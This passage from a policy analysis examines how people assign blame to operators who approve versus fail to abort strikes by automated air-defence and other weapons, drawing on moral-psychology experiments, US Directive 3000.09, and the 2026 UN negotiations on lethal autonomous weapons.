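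The students had read all the endings side by side, which might have led them to look for a difference. In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) repeated the first experiment with 313 Americans recruited online, each of whom read only one ending of each story. Readers rated the harmful act as more immoral than the omission, by 0.45 standard deviations in the tennis story and 0.47 in the witness story. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the act would give a harsher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the omission about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

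*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) combined 21 samples from 13 articles and also found an average effect of 0.45. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 0.77, so the true average could be slight or quite large. There were some signs that journals had favoured positive results, but the effect remained after most corrections for this. It was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for choices about what to do.

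These averages may overstate the effect for weapons operators, who have a duty to stop mistaken launches. *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, an earlier poster on the same project, reports a stronger effect in one statistical model when the person had no clear responsibility for the victim, but no significant difference in another model. The published analysis also found some indication that responsibility matters, but it included too few studies to confirm this.

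### Cause, intent and what seems normal

Many participants thought that John had caused less of the harm by keeping quiet. Of the 26 students who judged his silence less harshly and answered the questions about causation clearly, 22 gave this as a good reason for their judgment. When someone fails to act, the harm usually has another obvious cause, such as Lendl's own order or, for B, the computer's false label.

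People also care whether the harm would have happened without the person they are judging. In another of Spranca and colleagues' stories, a soldier wants to miss a radio message that would send him on a difficult mission. In one version he notices that the antenna points the wrong way and leaves it. In another he is blocking the antenna and doesn't step aside. He does nothing in either version, yet 14 of 27 participants thought blocking the antenna was worse. B could likewise argue that the weapon would have fired with nobody at the console.

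Bennett's measure, the number of ways a person could have brought about the harm, had much less influence. Up to a third of participants gave it some weight when they rated a story about appointing a weak prosecutor, but almost nobody did when another group compared the endings directly. This fits Bennett's view that the number does not matter morally, and it suggests that people distinguish acts from omissions on some other basis.

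A second explanation is that people see less intent behind omissions. Jamison and colleagues' participants thought the silent characters intended the harm less, by 0.28 standard deviations in the tennis story and 0.58 in the witness story, although both stories stated what the characters were thinking. The participants also rated the silent characters lower on causation, but that question asked whether John "understood" how his behaviour would affect Lendl, which is closer to foresight than to causation.

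A silent operator may be C or D instead of B, so it is often sensible to infer less intent from an omission. A juror who blames the silent operator less for that reason is not making a mistake. But the reason no longer applies once other evidence shows that the operator was B.

The third explanation is that acts seem more unusual than omissions, and people see unusual events as causes. Acts seem unusual because it is easier to imagine someone not doing what they did than doing something they didn't do. Spranca and colleagues suggest that the preference for omissions might reverse where people expect some action. An operator whose job is to catch mistakes behaves abnormally by doing nothing while an airliner is on the screen, although doing nothing is normal in a unit where hardly anyone ever aborts a launch.

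### When both the driver and the car make a mistake

A car that drives itself while a human monitors it resembles an exception-based weapon, because it carries on unless the human intervenes. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) described cars with a main driver and a second driver who could override the first. Either driver could be a human or a machine. When an intervention was missed, the main driver stayed on a course that would kill a pedestrian and the second driver failed to swerve. Participants rated both drivers on a 100-point scale.

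| Study | Participants | Material | Extra points for the human over the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short descriptions | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short descriptions | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between killing one pedestrian and killing five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the United States | Realistic newspaper articles | 2.6 |

People blamed the human more in every study, but the gap was tiny in the largest and most representative one. Whether the human was driving or monitoring made little consistent difference. People blamed monitors 6.8 points less than main drivers in the second study and 1.4 points more in the fifth, where the difference could easily be chance.

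People also blamed the machine less when a human was on board. In the first study, a machine that was driving scored 68 when another machine monitored it and 57 when a human did, though it made the same mistake. This supports Elish's worry about moral crumple zones. A manufacturer may be blamed less for a faulty weapon simply because an operator could have stopped it.

The study also included bad interventions, in which the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver steered into the pedestrian. The regression estimates from the first study imply a score of about 85 for a human who did this and about 76 for a human monitor who failed to swerve. The gap may reflect the usual preference for omissions, but it may also arise because the driver who steered was the only one at fault, while the monitor shared the mistake with another driver. Overriding a machine that is right also differs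 from approving a machine's mistake. These results therefore can't show whether people would blame A more than B.

### A pilot who cancels an approved strike

In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz used a military story taken from the plot of the film *Eye in the Sky*. A drone pilot is about to fire a missile at terrorists who are preparing a suicide bombing. Military and legal commanders have approved the strike, but the blast would endanger a child. The pilot either launches the missile or cancels the strike. Some participants instead read a version in which an autonomous drone or an AI makes the decision.

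In the first study, which recruited 720 people, 26% of those judging the human pilot thought it was wrong to cancel and 15% thought it was wrong to launch. The pilot also received more blame for cancelling. This reverses the usual pattern of blaming people more for causing harm than for allowing it, since launching endangers the child and cancelling leaves the bombers free to attack. For the artificial agents, a slightly larger share of participants thought launching was wrong than thought cancelling was, but this comparison excludes the many who denied that a machine could be a moral agent.

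The commanders' approval may explain part of the reversal. In a later study by Malle and colleagues, the pilot checked with the commanders and received full authority to decide. This pilot received 8.5 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, compared with over 20 points more for the ordinary pilot. A drop of that size could occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

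Orders cannot fully explain the result, because even the pilot with full authority received more blame for cancelling. When asked beforehand what the pilot should do, participants favoured launching, with an average of 83%. They may have blamed the pilot for cancelling mainly because they thought it was the wrong decision. Few people would want anyone to shoot down an airliner, so there is no reason to expect the same reversal for A and B.

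C's position is more like the pilot's. If C aborts and the aircraft turns out to be an attacker, C has gone against the commanders' wishes and people have died as a result. If C lets the weapon fire at an airliner, C can at least say that the battery was following its orders. Observers who reason like Malle's participants might judge the mistaken abort more harshly than the mistaken strike, even though aborting was the more cautious choice.

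### Approval and supervision compared

We found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that compares blame for approving an automated weapon's strike with blame for failing to abort one. The nearest comparison is a medical study, *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), in which 260 people each read one of three versions of a story. In all three, an AI system wrongly gives a hospital patient low priority and the patient dies. In one version a nurse has to authorise the system's decisions, in another the nurse intervenes only when necessary, and in the third the system runs without human control.

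The nurse received about the same blame for authorising as for supervising, and far less when the system ran alone. If the 260 people were split evenly, an experiment of this size would detect an effect of 0.45 standard deviations, the average in the meta-analysis, about five times in six. The similar ratings are therefore evidence against a gap that large, though the experiment could have missed a smaller one. The nurse made an honest mistake and was on duty to prevent such mistakes, so the result is more relevant to C, and to a consent-based operator who approves in error, than to A and B.

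A second experiment, with 520 people, varied whether the system responded to the right reasons and whether somebody understood its abilities and limits. When these conditions were missing, people blamed the hospital's board and IT staff more, but did not blame the nurse any less. They seem to have added to the total blame rather than shifted it from one person to another.

By contrast, one of the three studies in *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025; 628 participants in total) found that the more people blamed one agent for a harmful result, the less they blamed the other. The stories involved driving, medicine and military decisions, and in all of them a human and a machine acted independently. People may be more willing to divide blame between two independent agents than between a nurse and the hospital that installed the nurse's software. The paper also found that people blamed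 whichever agent had broken a norm, whether human or machine.

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) examined how responsible operators themselves feel. In the study, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone. In each emergency they had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all, but an AI system left some participants only one, two or four actions to choose from. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

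A consent-based console also offers a single proposal to accept or reject. A's honest colleagues might therefore feel little responsibility for what they approve, even though their names are in the log. Faas and colleagues did not include a drone that would proceed unless someone stopped it, so we can't tell whether an operator with a veto would feel even less responsible.

### A bias or a moral insight?

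Spranca and colleagues think people are applying a useful rule where it no longer makes sense. Harmful acts usually show more intent than harmful omissions, so it is generally reasonable to judge acts more harshly. But people still judge acts more harshly when the intent is equal. The rule is also convenient, because it lets people feel innocent while ignoring suffering they could easily relieve.

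The experiments alone cannot establish that blaming omissions less is a bias. Spranca and colleagues assume, partly because of Bennett's arguments, that the distinction between acts and omissions does not matter morally when intentions and results are the same. Someone who agrees with Foot could say that the 65% had noticed a real difference between interfering with Lendl and failing to help him. The participants had time to think, compared the endings directly and wrote down their reasons, so their answers were not just hasty reactions.

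One of the medical experiments gives better evidence of a mistake. Participants imagined an infection with a 20% chance of causing brain damage and a treatment that would prevent this but had a 15% chance of causing the same damage. In 13% of the comparisons, they rated doing nothing above the safer treatment. When Spranca and colleagues swapped the two risks, participants preferred the riskier treatment in only 2%. Ratings also favoured doing nothing when participants imagined being the patient. A right against interference can't justify that, because patients who choose their own treatment don't violate anyone's rights.

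This shows that some people avoid acting even without a good reason, but it doesn't show that Foot's distinction is an illusion. People could be too reluctant to act in general and still be right that killing is harder to justify than letting die.

Foot's defenders also can't simply appeal to common sense, since Spranca and colleagues point out that most participants in most of their experiments did not distinguish between acts and omissions. This fits Quinn's view rather well. If the distinction is mainly about justification, it should matter little when someone like John has no justification to offer, and more when there is some reason to cause the harm. In one story, a railway worker could divert a runaway train from three men towards two. Of 32 participants, 10 thought it better to switch the train and 9 thought it better to leave it, so their opinions are little help in deciding who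 is right.

### What jurors and operators might do

People's judgements of blame can have serious legal consequences, whether or not they are correct. When Spranca and colleagues asked the students to imagine being jurors in a lawsuit against John, 34 of the 57 would have made him pay more for recommending the dressing than for keeping quiet, and 14 would have awarded the same sum. Jamison and colleagues found the same tendency in the compensation their participants awarded. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient towards manufacturers when a driver and a car both make mistakes, and suggest that legislators may need to set the safety standards instead.

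An inquiry into a strike could reduce the tendency to blame a missed abort less than an approval by deciding what the operator knew, intended and had time to do before considering whether the operator pressed a key. Its members could still conclude that an approval was worse, but they would have to give a reason other than the key press itself.

Operators may also adapt to the blame they expect. DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011), in *The omission strategy*, propose that people choose omissions because others condemn them less. In a consent-based mode, an operator who wants to avoid blame has a reason not to approve a doubtful target. In an exception-based mode, the same operator has a reason not to abort, and any reluctance to defy commanders strengthens that reason. If crews behave this way, changing the mode would affect their decisions as well as the consequences of their lapses.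 Commanders who fear blame would also have a reason to prefer the exception-based mode, even where it leads to more wrongful strikes.

### An experiment with A and B

A direct test would give each participant one story about an air-defence battery that shoots down an airliner. Half would read about an operator who approves the strike and half about one who lets the veto window close. In each half, some operators would know that the aircraft was an airliner and want it destroyed, while others would honestly believe that it was an attacker. The story would have to make clear that the operator had enough time, that the abort control worked and that everyone on the crew knew the battery would fire if no one aborted. It should also state that the operator who lets the window close would have pressed an approval key if necessary.

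Participants would rate the operator's blame, intent and causal role, and then the blame of the commander and the designer. The experiment would need about 390 people in each group, or roughly 1,600 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between A and B. It would need about twice as many to test whether that gap is 0.2 standard deviations larger for malicious operators than for honest ones.

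Another group could read about an operator who presses an acceptance key on an exception-based weapon that would fire anyway. If people blamed this operator as much as A, they would probably be reacting to the visible decision to take part, since the key did not cause the launch. If they blamed the operator no more than B, whether the weapon needed approval would seem to matter more than whether the operator pressed a key. The researchers should also repeat the experiment with military officers, who may expect an operator to abort, whereas online volunteers may see only someone who did nothing.

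## Who may choose the mode under current rules?

To hold a commander answerable for running a battery in exception-based mode, an investigator has to establish who chose that mode and whether the rules allowed it. The United States has some of the most detailed public rules on that choice. No treaty deals specifically with weapons that select their own targets, and governments spent much of 2026 arguing about whether to negotiate one.

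### What the Pentagon asks of commanders and designers

The US Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. Its main categories correspond closely to the two modes. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though software may find, track and rank the candidates. Consent-based weapons therefore belong in this category. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Exception-based weapons belong to the "operator-supervised" type of autonomous weapon, in which an operator can step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

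In the US, most autonomous weapons need approval from two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. One review comes before formal development and another before any unit receives the weapon. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for an urgent military need, and several kinds of weapon are exempt.

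| Weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Consent-based, with no autonomous mode | No |
| Exception-based, defending an occupied base, ship or vehicle against sudden or mass attacks, and aimed only at equipment | No |
| Exception-based, defending deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, and aimed only at equipment | No |
| Autonomous, but using only non-lethal, non-physical means against equipment, such as jamming | No |
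| Exception-based, for attacking the enemy | Yes |
| Able to run in either mode, for attacking the enemy | Yes |

A new gun that worked like Phalanx would therefore not need this review, nor would a new version of Patriot that guarded an occupied base. An aircraft presumably counts as equipment even when people are aboard, so the limit to equipment targets would do little to protect the crew of a Tornado. The exemption covers only the senior review, so the weapon would still have to pass legal review and testing.

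Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. ARI objects that this phrase leaves open what counts as judgment. An operator who barely scans a recommendation before approving it might comply, and so might a force that fully automates the response. Other requirements are more definite. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must stop or ask the operator for further input. Trained operators must be able to understand the display, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off by clear procedures. If Patriot had met that standard in 2003, the tactical director might have known that the batteries were in automatic mode.

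Anyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. That includes a commander who orders an exception-based mode as well as the operator at the console. The directive makes particular officials answerable for fielding an unusual weapon, but it does not specify who may order the mode. For a familiar weapon exempt from senior review, that routine choice is left to the chain of command. To find out who was allowed to make it, an investigator would have to look in the unit's orders or in the rules of engagement, which armed forces seldom publish.

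The 2023 text still seems to be in force. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued in July that the definitions needed an update, and no revision appears to have followed by early December. Congress may act first, since a Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), but a committee vote does not change the law.

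### When waiting for approval costs lives

The short time available to respond is a good reason to treat defensive weapons more leniently. Suppose a missile will reach a ship 10 seconds after it appears on radar. If the computer needs 3 seconds to classify the missile and the interceptor needs 4 to reach it, the operator has 3 seconds left. If six missiles arrive together, the operator has half a second for each. In a consent-based mode, an operator who spends those seconds looking at the wrong screen lets the missiles hit, and much of the crew may die. In an exception-based mode, the same lapse does no harm as long as the computer classifies its targets correctly.

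The captain protects the crew partly by putting other people at risk, and airline passengers never agreed to share the dangers of naval service. This objection is serious near a busy air route.

The argument also concerns missiles, so it doesn't justify firing by default at every target. A designer could build a battery that fires by default only at tracks too fast to be airliners and waits for approval before firing at slower ones. Aegis crews do something similar when they reserve the fully automatic mode for anti-ship missiles. In the earlier example of 1,000 alerts, suppose 900 of the 980 real threats are that fast, while the other 80 and all 20 false targets are slower. The operator again runs out of time on a fifth of each group.

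| Arrangement | Real threats not engaged | Harmless targets struck |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for every target | 196 | 0 |
| Approval only for slower targets | 16 | 0 |
| Veto for every target | 0 | 4 |

With these numbers, the mixed arrangement is better than requiring approval for everything. It also does less harm than the fully exception-based mode if a wrongful strike is more than four times as bad as a missed threat. But the mixed arrangement depends on the computer's measurements and labels. Patriot misidentified a descending Tornado as a missile, so a badly designed filter might have fired at that aircraft by default. Whoever sets the speed limit also chooses the mode for every later track, perhaps years before anyone operates the console.

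### Attacking by default

Sharkey objects that attacking by default undermines legal presumptions protecting civilians, and makes no exception for missile defence. Sharkey doesn't list these presumptions, but Additional Protocol I contains two obvious candidates. Under Article 50, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat them as one. Article 52 has a similar rule for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Both rules favour holding fire when in doubt, but in an exception-based mode the weapon attacks if C is still in doubt when time runs out.

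This objection is strong in C's case but weak when a missile is skimming the sea towards a warship. The presumptions apply only where there is doubt, and a commander may have good reason to have no doubt about an object flying low over empty water at twice the speed of sound. Article 52 also doesn't fit C's problem perfectly, because it concerns doubt about how someone is using a normally civilian object, whereas C does not yet know what kind of object the track is.

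Sharkey could reply that hurried people stop noticing doubt because fast, automatic thinking settles on one interpretation and ignores missing evidence, but people can approve targets in the same hurried way. Sharkey attributes both Patriot shootdowns to the demand for a fast veto. By Scharre's account, however, the crew that shot down the Tornado had to approve the launch, so that case is better evidence for Sharkey's objection to hasty approval.

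Sharkey's conditions for controlling a specific attack are that "a commander or operator" has full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate, and a way to abort quickly. The person who starts the attack would presumably answer for it. Since nobody could properly choose an exception-based mode, Sharkey has no need to say who may. But a ban would not by itself determine who was to blame for breaking it.

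In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini use Sharkey's levels but reject a single rule for every weapon. They want human control to prevent unlawful strikes, make somebody accountable and ensure that a moral agent decides about people's lives. By default, a human would have to choose each target, either unaided or from a list. States could agree on exceptions based on the weapon's task, its location and how it works.

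Even a consent-based weapon would need such an exception. Amoroso and Tamburrini might allow a consent-based weapon for targets that planners had identified beforehand, or where a human had confirmed that no civilians were present. They might accept a veto for weapons that defend occupied sites or vehicles, and they mention Phalanx and Iron Dome. Weapons that loiter, swarm or learn would need more human control because they are harder to predict. Weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement after activation would remain unacceptable.

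The exception for defence needs a further condition. A Patriot battery guarding an occupied base would qualify because of what it defends, even if many airliners flew overhead and false alerts were common. Amoroso and Tamburrini's approach could handle this, since they want rules to take account of location, but negotiators would have to write the condition into the rules.

Unlike Wood, they don't think setting a weapon's rules in advance is generally enough. They criticise a Dutch proposal to count commanders' control at the planning stage, because planners cannot assess targets that turn up later. Under their own proposal, governments would decide which modes were available, and a commander would have to judge whether the conditions for an exception held. A commander who used a veto where the treaty required more would have broken a definite rule, which is easier to establish than a lack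 of "appropriate care". But the proposal places its obligations on states and does not identify which officer must judge whether an exception applies.

### Five seconds to object

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes a minimum of five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the engagement. It bases the figure partly on studies of drivers taking back control of automated cars. In under about three seconds, the drivers could not build even minimal awareness of their surroundings, and after about seven they gained little more. In research on identifying targets in combat, delays of about ten seconds in updating positions made identification much worse.

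These studies are a reason to reject a one-second window, but they only weakly support five seconds in particular. A driver can look up and see the road, while an air-defence operator has to work out what a symbol represents. The ten-second finding is about old information, so it does not show how much thinking time would be too much. ARI acknowledges that some missions need longer and presents five seconds only as a minimum.

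The minimum also covers time but not attention, so it would hardly help D if thirty alerts appeared at once. A rule that also limited the number of alerts per operator would give D a better chance.

ARI would exempt active protection systems, weapons that intercept rockets and shells, and other defences against incoming munitions. It would also let commanders waive the minimum when necessary. The exemption is sensible, but it may depend on the label that an operator is supposed to check. ARI uses the Tornado shootdown as an example of compressed decision-making, but that engagement might have fallen under the exemption because the computer mislabelled the aircraft.

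Both consent-based and exception-based weapons could comply with the minimum, because it mainly sets how long the operator has to respond and does not specify what happens if the operator does not respond in time. Only a waiver would connect a commander to the decision, and only if the commander recorded it.

### What the Red Cross would add

The ICRC has recommended effective human supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch a weapon off in time. It also wants to limit the situations in which commanders may choose the mode at all. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked governments in August to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Such weapons might attack soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, and police forces or criminals might acquire them.

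The ICRC would restrict the remaining weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks and warships. Other objects become military targets only through their use, location or purpose, and may stop being targets before the weapon strikes. For example, a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon. Missiles do not change in this way, so a commander can approve them as a class of target with much less risk.

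Neither limit deals directly with the mistake in C's case. A battery that attacks aircraft does not target people in the ICRC's sense, even though people are aboard. And an operator who sees an airliner labelled as a missile will think the battery is aiming at a military objective by nature. The restriction would help only if designers and commanders had to show that the system could reliably tell airliners from missiles. The working paper therefore also asks for realistic testing and predictable, reliable weapons.

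### The UN draft on judgement and control

The working paper was addressed to government experts who met from 2024 to 2026 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to agree on elements of a possible new instrument. The Convention has 128 parties and already restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Paragraph 25 of the experts' report, which EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) analyses, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator.

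According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the chair explained that this description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. On that reading, a battery with both modes would be covered even when its crew approved every launch. The chair also distinguished a specific group of targets that personnel had selected themselves, such as a particular formation, from a category within which the system selects targets. A battery told to shoot at "incoming missiles" is selecting targets within a category.

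Sari points out in EJIL: Talk! that the description could also cover loose networks in which one sensor finds a target, another confirms it and a distant launcher fires. The combination might change from one engagement to the next, which could make it hard to establish whose choice of mode governed a particular launch.

Paragraph 36 of the draft dealt with human judgement and control. The group's earlier version, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2026), had called for "context-appropriate" judgement and control, which left room for different modes in different settings. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty summarised the paragraph's main parts as they stood on 1 September.

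| Part of the draft | What it could mean for an exception-based battery |
|---|---|
| A "responsible chain of command" oversees the weapon, so that a human can assess legal and ethical compliance | Officers must oversee its use, but need not approve every target |
| Limits on the type of target, area, time, scale and number of engagements | A commander may use the mode only within set bounds |
| Only a human can change the targets or mission parameters | The computer may not switch itself out of the consent-based mode, if the mode counts as a parameter |
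| Humans can deactivate or neutralise the weapon | The crew must be able to shut the battery down, but need not have time to stop each launch |

The first part comes closest to making someone answerable for the mode. But a chain of command includes several people, and a government could comply without recording which officer chose the mode. Before the report's adoption, Turkey's representative put on record a permissive reading of the draft, under which it allowed autonomous functions, including for self-protection, within limits that a human had authorised beforehand and did not require constant direct control. A commander who switched on the exception-based mode at the start of a shift could rely on that reading.

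### What governments decided in 2026

The experts adopted their report by consensus in early September. EJIL: Talk! gives the date as 4 September, while Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) says countries agreed on Saturday, which was the 5th. The dates probably differ because the chair had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device for continuing past a deadline without changing the official date.

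Negotiators weakened the text before adopting it. According to an anonymously sourced press report relayed by Yu (2026) in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, US and Russian diplomats removed a requirement for "predictable and reliable" operation in the last fifteen hours of negotiations. That change would matter most for designers, and for commanders who need to know how often a battery will mislabel an airliner before they can responsibly let it fire by default. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the experts' report did not reflect all the progress they had made, but was still a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

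The treaty's Review Conference took up the report in Geneva in November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on a set of rules (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). About 100 countries supported legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Farge, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, 2026).

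*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account published by the advocacy group Lex International, describes how the supporters gave way. The proposed treaty protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements", and then an instrument with no such description. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by half past three.

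Governments agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. The conference therefore created no duty to require approval, provide a minimum veto window or identify the officer who chooses a mode. Any one of the 128 parties can block such a duty in the next round too. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that governments should be ready to consider a process outside the UN framework. No single country could block a treaty made that way, but it would bind only the countries that joined, and the main opponents of binding rules would have little reason to join.
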